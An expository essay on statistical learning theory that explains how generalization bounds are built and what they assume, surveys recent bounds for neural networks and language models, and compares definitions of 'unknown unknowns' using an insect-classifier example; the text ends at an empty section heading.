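# Known and unknown unknowns in learning theory: what generalization error captures and what it leaves out

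## What does generalization error measure, and what must be assumed to bound it?

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how well a rule learned from examples will work on new cases. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis laid much of its groundwork around 1970. The theory's central quantity is generalization error, the average loss of a fixed predictor on new cases from a stated source. Nobody can observe this error directly, but theorems called generalization bounds give limits on it based on a finite sample.

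Generalization error is a known unknown because its possible values are known in advance, though its actual value is uncertain. An unknown unknown is a possibility that the model does not represent, so it receives no weight in any calculation. Whether a bound on generalization error protects against such possibilities depends on the theorems' assumptions, which are easiest to see by building a bound from its parts.

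### The parts of a learning problem

Suppose the staff of a nature reserve want a program that sorts photographs from automatic cameras under ten labels, including deer, fox, boar and, for photographs that show no animal, "empty". People have labelled several thousand photographs, and a learning algorithm uses them to pick a rule for labelling the rest. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, a textbook for courses at the University of Copenhagen, describes this setting, called supervised learning, using the following components.

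- The input space $\mathcal{X}$ contains every photograph the program could receive.
- The label set $\mathcal{Y}$ contains the ten permitted answers.
- A predictor, or hypothesis, $h$ assigns a label to each photograph. The hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of predictors among which the algorithm chooses.
- The loss $\ell(y', y)$ is a number for how bad it is to answer $y'$ when the truth is $y$. The zero-one loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.
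- The distribution $p(X,Y)$ gives the probability of each pairing of a photograph with its correct label. It stands for the reserve, its animals, its weather and its cameras, and nobody knows it.

Given a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled photographs, the empirical error of $h$ is its average loss on the sample, and the generalization error (or risk) is its expected loss on a new pair from $p$:

$$\hat{L}(h,S) = \frac{\ell(h(X_1),Y_1) + \cdots + \ell(h(X_n),Y_n)}{n}, \qquad L(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim p}\,[\ell(h(X),Y)].$$

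With the zero-one loss, $L(h)$ is the probability that $h$ mislabels the next photograph. The generalization gap is $L(h)$ minus the error on the training sample. Some papers call this gap the "generalization error", which can mislead readers because a predictor that mislabels 90% of both the training photographs and new ones has a gap of zero.

People choose the loss, and the choice matters a great deal. Seldin's example is a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000. A missed fire then counts 1,500 times as much as a false alarm, and the ratio would be higher in a more expensive house. Any outcome assigned zero loss adds nothing to $L(h)$, even if people care about it.

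### One predictor and a held-out sample

Take a predictor that the staff settled on before looking at a further test set of $n$ photographs. Write $Z_i$ for its loss on the $i$-th of them. Each $Z_i$ lies between 0 and 1. If the photographs come independently from $p$, the $Z_i$ are independent too, and each has mean $L(h)$. The empirical error is their average, so the problem is the same as estimating the bias of a coin from $n$ tosses. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray:

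$$\Pr\left(|\hat{L}(h,S) - L(h)| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The proof shows where the assumptions are used. For any $\lambda > 0$, the deviations $Z_i - L(h)$ add up to at least $n\varepsilon$ exactly when $e^{\lambda \sum_i (Z_i - L(h))}$ is at least $e^{\lambda n\varepsilon}$. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its mean, so the probability of this is at most the mean of the exponential divided by $e^{\lambda n\varepsilon}$. Because the $Z_i$ are independent, the mean of the exponential is a product of $n$ means. Each of those is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$ because the loss stays inside an interval of length 1. The probability is therefore at most $e^{n\lambda^2/8 - \lambda n\varepsilon}$, which is smallest at $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The same bound holds for deviations in the other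 direction, and adding the two gives the factor of 2.

Call the right-hand side $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample,

$$|L(h) - \hat{L}(h,S)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 10,000 photographs and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the margin is $\sqrt{3.69/20{,}000} \approx 0.0136$, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the predictor mislabels 400 of the 10,000, the staff can put its generalization error between 2.6% and 5.4%. The 95% confidence means that, if test sets were drawn at random repeatedly, the measured error would differ from the generalization error by more than the margin on at most one test set in twenty. The staff cannot tell from the data whether theirs is such a test set.

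The formula does not depend on the size of the photographs, the number of labels or the inner workings of the predictor, so a neural network with a billion parameters gets the same 1.4-point margin as a rule that fits on an index card. The margin is also somewhat wider than necessary. Columbia University's lecture slides *Generalization theory* (2023) note that this simple form ignores that an error rate near 0 or 1 fluctuates less than one near a half.

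### Choosing among many predictors

All this requires the predictor to be independent of the sample. In Seldin's example of how easily this fails, a team tests a nearest-neighbour classifier (which copies the labels of the most similar training cases), dislikes the result, trains a neural network, sees a lower error on the same test set and adopts the network. The network's test error is now a biased estimate, because the test set helped to select the network.

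One repair is to ask for a guarantee that covers every candidate at once. Suppose the class contains $M$ predictors. For any one of them, the chance that the sample misleads by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The chance that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their chances (the union bound), so the chance that the sample misleads about any member of the class is at most $2Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Solving as before, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

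$$|L(h) - \hat{L}(h,S)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With a million predictors, 10,000 photographs and 95% confidence, the margin is $\sqrt{17.5/20{,}000} \approx 0.0296$, or about 3.0 percentage points. The staff can try a million classifiers on one test set and keep whichever looks best, with a margin a little over twice as wide as for a single classifier. The margin depends on $M$ only through its logarithm, which in base 2 is the number of bits needed to identify one member of the class.

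When the class is too large for the sample, the guarantee still holds but is too loose to be useful. Seldin gives the example of predicting from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or odd day. There are $2n$ students, the sample has $n$ of them, and the class contains all $2^{2n}$ ways of assigning "even" or "odd" to the students. Some member of the class fits the sample perfectly, but it can only guess for the other students, so its expected error is at least 25%. With $M = 2^{2n}$, the formula gives a margin above 83 percentage points for every sample size.

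The error budget $\delta$ can be divided unequally among predictors. If $h$ receives a share $\pi(h)$, with the shares fixed before anyone sees the sample and summing to at most 1, then $\ln(1/\pi(h))$ replaces $\ln M$ in the margin for $h$. This is the Occam's razor bound. A common choice is to halve the share for each extra bit in the predictor's shortest known description, which gives predictors with shorter descriptions tighter bounds.

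### Infinite classes: the VC and PAC-Bayes bounds

Most classes of practical interest are infinite, and the union bound then gives nothing directly. Vapnik and Chervonenkis saw that a finite sample can only tell apart finitely many kinds of behaviour. Rules of the form "answer yes above this threshold" are infinite in number, yet they can label $n$ points on a line in just $n+1$ ways. The VC dimension $d$ of a class is the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. For a question with two answers, such as "animal or empty", the VC bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every $h$ in the class:

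$$L(h) \le \hat{L}(h,S) + \sqrt{\frac{8\ln\left(2\left((2n)^{d}+1\right)/\delta\right)}{n}}.$$

The term $(2n)^d + 1$ replaces $M$ and bounds the number of distinct labellings the class can produce on $2n$ inputs. There are $2n$ inputs because the proof compares the real sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size, then applies the union bound to the labellings of the two together. When $d$ is infinite, no bound of this kind is available, because for every sample size there are a distribution and a set of labelling rules on which the expected worst gap in the class is at least 25 points.

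The VC margin can be large even for simple classifiers. A linear classifier on colour images of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs and VC dimension 3,073. Its VC margin stays above 100 percentage points until the sample reaches roughly 330,000 images.

PAC-Bayes bounds measure complexity by what the algorithm did with the data. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) The analyst fixes a prior distribution $\pi$ over predictors before seeing the sample. After training, the algorithm returns another distribution $\rho$, called the posterior, and labels each new photograph with a predictor picked at random from it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $\rho$ at once,

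$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[L(h)] \le \mathbb{E}_{\rho}[\hat{L}(h,S)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The complexity term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)$, which measures how far $\rho$ has moved from the prior $\pi$. With 10,000 photographs, the margin is about 2 percentage points if the algorithm ignores the data and keeps the prior, because the divergence is then zero, and about 50 points if the divergence is 5,000. Seldin compares the VC bound to a buffet where customers pay at the door for everything on offer, and PAC-Bayes to a restaurant where they pay for the dishes they took. The bound holds even if the prior is inaccurate, but a poor prior makes it looser.

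These theorems don't assume that the class contains a perfect predictor, so they don't guarantee low error. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example in arithmetic modulo 19. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. One of the 361 straight lines fits these points, and so does one function from a class of 361 cubics with fixed leading terms, but the two disagree about where 0 goes. The finite-class bound is the same for both classes. A small class keeps the gap small, but whether it contains an accurate function depends on the learner's inductive bias, meaning whatever leads it to prefer one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well.

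### What the bounds deliver for large neural networks

For a long time, generalization bounds guaranteed very little about neural networks. A bound on an error rate is "vacuous" when it exceeds 100%, or more loosely when it is no better than guessing. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports a typical case: a network with 4.2 million parameters misreads 0.82% of unseen handwritten digits, but the classical PAC-Bayes bound on its weights is 946.8%. The usual explanation, repeated in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), is that the number of parameters makes the bound's complexity term far larger than the sample size. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) reports that bounds based on the size of the weights are also generally vacuous, sometimes rank networks in the wrong order, and often contain constants that nobody can compute.

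Researchers have since found several ways round the problem, most of which certify something slightly different from the original network. One is to compress the network until its description is short. Another, used by Bazinet and colleagues, is to train a simpler surrogate that has a good bound of its own, then measure on unlabelled data how often the surrogate and the network disagree. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, retrain the network several times, leaving out a different part of the data each time. On the part left out, they measure the error of a nearest-neighbour rule that works on the network's internal representation of the images, and how often that rule disagrees with the retrained network. They also measure, on fresh unlabelled inputs, how often the retrained network disagrees with the original. The sum of these three quantities, each with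 its statistical margin, bounds the error of the original network.

| Classifier and image set | Measured error | Certified error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 network, CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | 5.8% | 17.4% | Bazinet and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 network, CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% | Göring and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 network, CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | 19.4% | 44.6% | Göring and colleagues |
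| Nearest-neighbour rule on a frozen pretrained network, ImageNet (1,000 labels) | 20.9% | 23.1% | Göring and colleagues |

The comparable certificate for CIFAR-10 was about 58% in 2022, so progress has been fast. But the tightest figure in the table is tight because the network behind the ImageNet rule was trained on other data. The certificate therefore reduces to a test on about 10,000 held-out photographs, and its margin of 2.2 points arises in much the same way as the 1.4 points worked out above. Göring and colleagues place their proof nearer to the hold-out tradition than to capacity theory.

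Other work studies the training procedure instead of the class of predictors. A procedure is stable if swapping one training example for another barely changes the result, and stability limits the gap. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) check stability on the actual training set using formal verification, which computes provable limits on what a program can do. Their bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than earlier, equally rigorous ones. Their main result is about the gap averaged over possible training sets, which is weaker than a result about the particular network that was trained.

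*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) gives non-vacuous bounds for compressed language models as large as LLaMA2-70B (70 billion parameters). Its bounds count tokens, the word fragments that a model predicts one by one, which are far more numerous than the whole documents that earlier bounds counted as independent cases. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) derives a bound that tightens as models grow, because larger models have less variable losses and degrade less when their weights are stored at lower precision.

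A non-vacuous bound can still be only slightly better than guessing. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), the small model GPT-2 has a measured loss of 7.37 bits per token and a certified loss of 14.84, while guessing uniformly over the vocabulary gives a loss of 15.62. With a smaller calibration set, the certified loss rises to 20.11, which is worse than guessing.

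The strongest result for the way developers now train models comes from Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, using automatic checkers to reward correct answers. They then distilled what it had learned into an update with a short description. The guaranteed accuracy is within 6% to 11% of the measured accuracy, and the compressed models keep 84% to 97% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. These results required roughly 440,000 to 2.5 million training problems per domain.

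### "For every distribution"

Textbooks often advertise these theorems as distribution-free, and the phrase is easy to misread. Written out with the distribution in view, the held-out bound has this form:

$$\text{for every } p: \quad \Pr_{S\sim p^n}\left(L_p(h) \le \hat{L}(h,S) + \varepsilon\right) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The theorem assumes that the sample and the future cases over which $L_p$ averages come from the same distribution $p$. This distribution can be anything, and nobody has to know what it is. But if the risk is taken over a different distribution $q$, the statement is false in general. Consider a predictor that is right on every photograph that $p$ can produce and wrong on all others. Its empirical error is zero on every sample from $p$, however large, but if $q$ produces only the other photographs, its error under $q$ is 100%.

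Seldin makes two assumptions, that the sample is i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) and that new cases come from the same distribution as the sample, and warns that the results are invalid without them. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter. The newest bounds are subject to the same condition. Zhu and colleagues note that theirs apply only when the deployment distribution matches the training distribution, unless someone supplies labelled data from the new domain.

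That exception can be mistaken for robustness. Göring and colleagues split the target data itself, so their certificate for ImageNet-V2, a later re-collection of ImageNet-style test images, uses labelled images from ImageNet-V2. They write that the certificate "extends to distribution shift" because it also gives non-vacuous values there, but this is the same theorem applied separately to a second distribution. It doesn't help someone who has labels from the old source and must act on the new one.

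### Five things held fixed

The analyst must fix the hypothesis class, or the prior, before using the sample, and can make sure this happens. The theorems also require five features of the situation to stay the same from the sample through the last case the predictor is used on, which is largely outside the analyst's control.

1. **The inputs.** Every future case is a member of $\mathcal{X}$. If $\mathcal{X}$ contains all pixel grids of a certain size, it already covers any animal that might walk past, and the trouble with a new species is that $p$ gives it little or no weight. A sensor that records heat or sound delivers something outside $\mathcal{X}$ altogether.

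2. **The labels.** Every input has a correct answer in $\mathcal{Y}$. A lynx in front of the reserve's cameras has none among the ten labels, unless someone had thought to include "other".

3. **The loss.** The loss table contains every consequence that matters, and its entries have a known maximum. The margin scales with that maximum. For the fire alarm, 1.4 points of a loss that can reach 3,000,000 kroner is about 41,000 kroner per case, some twenty times the cost of calling the fire brigade. A harm with no known ceiling leaves Hoeffding's inequality with nothing to work on.

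4. **The distribution.** The pairs of input and label occur with the same probabilities in use as in the sample. New cameras, a hard winter or a change in what people mean by "fox" would each break this.

5. **The independence of cases.** Each case in the sample is a separate draw. Wildlife cameras fire in bursts, and 10,000 photographs may be 200 bursts of 50 nearly identical frames. If the predictor is right or wrong on a whole burst together, the effective sample size is 200, and the margin for one fixed predictor grows from 1.4 points to 9.6. Some bounds do without full independence: those of Lotfi and colleagues allow each token to depend on the tokens before it, and use martingales, sequences whose next step has a known average given the past, in place of independent draws.

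## What counts as an unknown unknown for a learning system?

Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defense secretary, popularized the phrase "unknown unknowns" in 2002. Machine learning researchers have used it for at least four things: parts of the world that a system's model leaves out, uncertainty for which nobody knows the probabilities, mistakes that a system makes with high confidence, and cases missing from its training data. An error can be an unknown unknown in one of these senses but not in another, though people often treat them as one idea.

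Biologists check the health of streams by netting the insects that live in them and identifying each one, which is slow work. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) describes a vision system that a group at Oregon State University trained to identify the insects, using images of 54 groups of stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies. The system did well on a separate test set. But real nets also bring up leaves, twigs and other creatures, and the system assigns every image to one of the 54 groups, so it would label a photograph of a leaf as an insect.

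### Parts of the world outside the model

Dietterich defines known unknowns as the uncertain aspects of the world that a computer can reason about explicitly, and unknown unknowns as the aspects that its models do not capture. For a medical program that stores a probability for each combination of listed diseases and symptoms, the patient's disease is a known unknown, while a disease missing from the list is an unknown unknown. Inaccuracies in a model also count as known unknowns. If a robot's estimate of its position may be off by a few centimetres, an engineer can put a range around the estimate and choose the plan that does best in the worst case within that range.

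Dietterich divides the history of AI in the same way. From 1958 to 1984 researchers worked mostly on known knowns: proving theorems, planning in simple artificial worlds, and playing chess and checkers. A chess program might miss the best move, but only because it had not searched far enough. The period of known unknowns began around 1980 with applications such as medical diagnosis. Judea Pearl and colleagues developed practical ways to represent uncertainty about many variables at once, and it became standard to list the uncertain variables, define a joint probability distribution over them, and condition it on observations. In 2017 Dietterich thought a third period had begun, in which AI systems must handle things that nobody has put into the model.

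Dietterich gives two reasons against relying on a complete model as the remedy. One is that nobody can list everything the model would have to include. For example, they can't list every condition an action needs to succeed, which AI researchers call the qualification problem. A car needs fuel, a charged battery and working parts to start, but it also needs a tailpipe with no potato in it. Nor can anyone list all of an action's consequences, which is called the ramification problem.

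The other reason is that learning a complete model would take too much data. Dietterich sums up learning theory as the rule that error grows with the complexity of the model and shrinks with the size of the training set. For example, there are $2^{1024}$ yes-or-no rules that depend on ten yes-or-no facts, and with 10,000 cases the bound for finite classes gives a 95% margin of about 19 percentage points. With twenty facts, the same margin takes about ten million cases. This is the weaker argument, because in practice the amount of data needed depends on the learner's inductive bias, while even a good inductive bias can't complete the list of things that can block a tailpipe.

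### Uncertainty without known probabilities

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, instead distinguishes risk from epistemic uncertainty, using terms from safety engineering. In that field, an undesired outcome counts as a harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected severity of harm when people know the distribution of outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty arises when they don't know the distribution, or know only part of it, because they lack knowledge that someone could in principle gather. Safety means minimizing both.

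Most learning algorithms rely on empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the predictor with the lowest average loss on the training sample. Varshney argues that this deals only with risk. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) develops the argument, and together the two papers identify four gaps.

- The training sample may come from a different distribution than the cases the system will meet, and nobody may be able to find out which.
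- Even a sample from the right distribution can leave large regions of inputs and labels empty, because cases there are rare. The predictions in those regions depend entirely on inductive bias.
- The theory is about averages, but a deployed system meets a limited number of cases, and its losses on them can be far above the expected loss.
- The loss is an abstract distance between the predicted label and the true one. In lending, the usual choice reflects the lender's wish to approve people who will repay. It ignores the applicant's wish for a loan and society's wish for fair treatment of different groups.

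Varshney concludes that empirical risk minimization is enough for choosing which news story a web portal shows first, where data are plentiful and mistakes do little harm, but not for medical diagnosis, loan approval or prison sentencing.

The gap due to limited numbers is a known unknown. If a diagnostic rule errs on 1% of patients and a clinic uses it on ten, the chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%, assuming the cases are independent. The boundary between known and unknown unknowns is better defined by whether the sample is evidence about the distribution that matters than by whether people know the distribution, since generalization bounds hold without that knowledge.

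Varshney's boundary also differs from Dietterich's. One of the remedies that Varshney and Alemzadeh propose is a safety margin. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever is uncertain about the situation, $L(h,\theta)$ for the risk of the predictor $h$ in that situation, and $L^*(\theta)$ for the lowest risk that anyone could achieve knowing $\theta$. The designer then looks for the $h$ that minimizes

$$\max_{\theta}\,\bigl(L(h,\theta) - L^*(\theta)\bigr).$$

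The designer needs no probabilities for the values of $\theta$, so this is a way of handling Varshney's epistemic uncertainty. Dietterich would see it as handling known unknowns, because someone has to list the possible values of $\theta$ before computing the maximum. For the insect system, $\theta$ could be the share of stoneflies in the next stream, but it won't include leaves unless the designer has thought of them.

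### Confident mistakes

Much of the machine learning literature uses the term more narrowly. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost call an error a known unknown if the classifier had low confidence in its answer, and an unknown unknown if the classifier was confident and wrong. Confidence here is a score that the classifier attaches to each answer, and people often use it to decide which answers to check. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a system in which a person checks whether a photograph shows a cat only if the model is unsure, so nobody checks the model's confident mistakes.

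Attenberg and colleagues worked on a classifier that kept advertisements off web pages containing hate speech, and random checks almost never caught its serious mistakes. Suppose 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and the classifier errs on 5% of pages of each kind. Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 contain hate speech, and the classifier misses about one of them and wrongly flags about 1,000 harmless pages. Checking the pages on which the classifier is least confident finds more errors, but those errors are known unknowns.

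The researchers paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to find pages that would fool the classifier. The early versions of the task failed. People waited up to several hours to learn whether they had succeeded. Many submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find, and others cheated. The final version showed the classifier's answer immediately, set a separate task for each kind of error, and paid up to 50 cents per error, with more for errors the classifier made confidently.

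The classifier had mislabeled about 27% of the pages people submitted for the hate speech task, against 9% of a random sample spread evenly over the range of confidence scores. For a second classifier, which looked for adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors people found, the classifier had been completely confident that an offensive page was harmless. The comparison slightly favors the method, since people could see the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page. A more informative result is that a new model trained on the errors alone learned to label them fairly accurately, which suggests that people had found whole areas the classifier got wrong, not just scattered oddities.

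Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the search for unknown unknowns. In their example, a classifier trained only on black dogs and on white or brown cats may learn to go by colour, and then confidently call a white dog a cat. Their method needs no access to the classifier's workings or its training data. It starts with the cases that the classifier put into one class with confidence above 0.65, and a person then labels a limited number of them.

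The algorithm first sorts the cases into groups with similar features and similar confidence, and gives each group a short description. It then treats the groups like slot machines with unknown payouts, which is known as a multi-armed bandit problem. After trying one case from each group, it repeatedly picks the group with the highest sum of the average reward so far and a bonus that is larger for groups it has tried less often. The person labels a random case from that group. The reward is 1 if the label reveals an error and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for the person's time. Because each label uses up a case, older results from a group count for less as the group empties.

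The researchers tested this on three collections of text and one of pet photographs, with enough labels for 20% of the cases. The errors were concentrated in certain groups. Their entropy, which measures how evenly they spread over the groups, was 32% to 37% lower than in random groups of the same sizes. On the pet photographs, where the training set had only black dogs and no black cats, the algorithm repeatedly chose white chihuahuas and brown dogs and rarely chose white cats. It did better there than choosing cases at random, choosing the least confident cases, or choosing the cases least like the training data. But it assumes that errors cluster and that the recorded features can describe the clusters. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that if the features can't do this, no algorithm will beat blind search.

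Other researchers soon disputed what such a search should look for. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, found that the bandit algorithm tends to return near-duplicates, such as one tabby cat after another beside a cage. They proposed a measure that scores a set of errors higher when it is similar to more of the test cases, and their search scored 24% to 46% higher on it than the bandit. Their search also beat asking about the least confident cases. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, reran that last comparison on a thousand random samples from each of the same four datasets and got the opposite result. They blame the measure, which can score many easy, low-confidence errors higher than a few confident ones.

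Maurer and Bennette also make the more basic objection that some errors are expected. If a classifier's scores are accurate, it should be wrong on 35% of the cases where it reports 65% confidence, so finding those errors shows only that it is working properly. They prefer to search for overconfidence, where the score is higher than the actual rate of correct answers.

I think the objection can go further, because overconfidence is still an average over one distribution, and a confident error on a case from $p$ already counts in full towards the generalization error $L(h)$. A bound on $L(h)$ limits how common such errors are but doesn't show which cases they occur on. The insect system might label the leaf a mayfly with a confidence of 0.3, which would make the leaf a known unknown in this sense even though the system has no label for leaves.

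The usage has lasted anyway. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019), crowd workers look for counterexamples to simple rules that approximate a classifier's confident decisions. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a public contest to find images that classifiers get wrong. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (2022) finds confident errors in predictions of which students will succeed in online courses.

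### Missing examples and hidden classes

Chung, Haas and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Unknown Examples For ML Model Generalization*, define the unknown unknowns as the examples in the test set $T$ that are absent from the training set $S$, or $U = T - S$, and reject the definition based on confidence. They call the examples missing by chance benign, because collecting more data fixes the problem, and those missing because of how people collected the data malignant. A census, for instance, has trouble reaching homeless people and undocumented immigrants, and repeating it in the same way would miss them again.

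Taken literally, the definition is too broad for photographs. No two are exactly alike, so $U$ is the whole test set, including all the new cases that an ordinary bound covers. Chung and colleagues estimate the number of malignant examples, which are the interesting part of $U$, from how often the known examples recur across several overlapping sources. Their method assumes covariate shift, which means the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same. The method doesn't apply to a leaf, because a leaf has no correct answer among the 54.

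Abrahao, Wang and colleagues (2021) directly address cases like the leaf in *Model Rectification via Unknown Unknowns Extraction from Deployment Samples*. Their unknown unknowns are examples from hidden classes, which are distinct from the known classes and absent from the training data. They give the example of doctors early in the COVID-19 pandemic who tried to work out which bacterium was causing an unusual number of pneumonia cases, when the cause was a new virus.

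### Which assumption fails

These definitions are easier to compare if we ask which fixed element of the theory fails in each. The leaf can illustrate all five possibilities, though the input description and the hypothesis class require imagining a few extra details.

| Element that fails | The leaf photograph | Closest usage |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Leaves are common in real nets but absent from the training images. | Malignant missing examples (Chung and colleagues); an unknown distribution (Varshney) |
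| Label set | None of the 54 names is right. | Hidden classes (Abrahao and colleagues) |
| Input description | If the camera recorded only outlines, a leaf and an insect could produce the same input. | The situation that Lakkaraju and colleagues assume away |
| Loss | Calling a leaf a stonefly costs the same as confusing two mayflies, even if it makes a polluted stream look healthy. | Human costs missing from the loss (Varshney and Alemzadeh) |
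| Hypothesis class | Given leaf images and a label for them, the available rules might still be too simple to tell leaves from insects. | A classifier that is not expressive enough, one cause of confident errors in Bansal and Weld |

Dietterich's definition is the most general, since a model can leave something out in any of these places. A confident error is better understood as a symptom, because any of the five failures can produce one, and so can bad luck when all five assumptions hold.

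Neither the training distribution nor the label set covers the leaf. Developers would have to add both leaf images and a new label, because annotators need the label to mark the images correctly and the algorithm needs the images to learn it. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, nevertheless class inputs from outside the label set as a form of distribution shift, alongside cases such as a pneumonia detector trained on summer X-rays and used in winter, when the disease is more common. Developers can correct for the winter shift by giving the existing pneumonia cases more weight, but reweighting can't help with leaves if the training data has no leaf images.

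### Where the usual breakdown of error puts the leaf

Learning theorists often divide a predictor's error into parts in order to see what would reduce it. The version in Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), uses four predictors. Let $h^*$ be the best of all possible functions from inputs to labels, $h_{\mathcal{H}}$ the best in the hypothesis class, $\hat{h}$ the one in the class with the lowest empirical error, and $\tilde{h}$ the one that the algorithm actually returns, usually before it has found $\hat{h}$ exactly. Then

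$$L(\tilde{h}) - L(h^*) = \underbrace{L(h_{\mathcal{H}}) - L(h^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{L(\hat{h}) - L(h_{\mathcal{H}})}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{L(\tilde{h}) - L(\hat{h})}_{\text{optimization}}.$$

Bottou and Bousquet average each part of the error over possible training sets. A larger function class lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error, which more data reduces. Stopping the algorithm early raises the optimization error but can be worthwhile if the time saved lets the algorithm process more examples.

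The three parts always add up to the total, but they don't cover everything that can go wrong, because all three are differences between averages over the same distribution $p$. If leaves have probability zero under $p$, they contribute zero to each part.

Changing the distribution is not enough to include them in the breakdown. Suppose the averages run over the contents of a real net, and 10% of the photographs show leaves. Every function from images to the 54 names, including $h^*$, is wrong on every leaf. Leaves therefore add 10 percentage points to the risk of each of the four predictors, and these cancel in each difference. A system could give absurd answers on a tenth of its cases and have no excess error. The leaves appear in the breakdown only after someone has thought of them and added a label such as "not an insect".

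Abrahao and colleagues instead count hidden classes as estimation error, because the training data are at fault. This is consistent if the sample may come from a different distribution than the test cases, but it gives up the property that makes estimation error useful, which is that it vanishes as the sample grows. In the simplest bound that Bottou and Bousquet use, estimation error is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of examples. Ten million more photographs of stoneflies would not reduce the error on leaves. Mohseni and colleagues add a separate term, distributional error, for the extra error when the training and test distributions differ. This term describes a change in the distribution better, but it still requires a correct label and a loss for every case.

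### Can every uncertainty have a probability?

Varshney mentions that some decision theorists think probability can capture all uncertainty, but does not argue against them. If they are right, there may be no distinction between known and unknown unknowns. Their argument is that because people have to act, biologists deciding whether to trust the insect system must give some weight to the possibility of leaves. If the biologists' choices between bets are consistent, those choices imply a probability. On this view, the biologists should write down that 5% of the photographs will show leaves and act on that estimate.

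Statisticians who are unsure of a distribution's parameters routinely put a probability distribution over them, and Dietterich counts such models among the methods for known unknowns. This is a strong objection to separating known from unknown unknowns by whether people know the distribution.

The objection is much weaker against Dietterich's own boundary. In the standard recipe, someone lists the variables before assigning probabilities to them. The objection shows that anything on the list can have a probability, but it doesn't determine what goes on the list. Biologists who say "5% leaves", for example, have already listed leaves as a possibility.

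They could reserve the 5% for "something else" without saying what. But to apply that number to a particular photograph, they need to know how likely "something else" is to produce such a photograph, and the label gives them no basis for estimating that. If it does so a tenth as often as the listed insects, the probability that the photograph shows something else falls from 5% to about 0.5%. If it does so a hundred times as often, the probability rises to about 84%.

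A defender of the objection could reply that the list of possible images already contains every grid of pixels, so a probability distribution over the grids and their labels would leave out no image. But for images unlike any in the sample, those probabilities would come almost entirely from the analyst's starting assumptions, which is Varshney and Alemzadeh's point about regions without data. The list also doesn't include the consequences of mislabelling an image.

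The biologists also don't get a guarantee by assigning a probability to leaves. Suppose a bound shows, with 95% confidence, that the system errs on at most 5% of insect photographs. If 5% of the photographs in use show leaves, and the system gets all of those wrong, the overall error is at most $0.95 \times 5\% + 5\%$, or 9.75%. The sample of insects supports the bound on insect photographs, but the biologists guessed the share of leaves. If leaves make up 30% of the next net, the limit rises to 33.5%, and the biologists could not have learned this from any test on insect photographs.

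## What does a low generalization error say about cases never seen before?

A test on insect photographs gives the biologists some information about $h$'s errors on insects not yet photographed, but none about its errors on leaves. A mayfly photograph taken tomorrow will not match any earlier one pixel for pixel, but if it comes from the same stream and the same camera, $L(h)$ already covers it, because $L(h)$ is an average over everything the source can produce.

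### Unseen inputs from the same source

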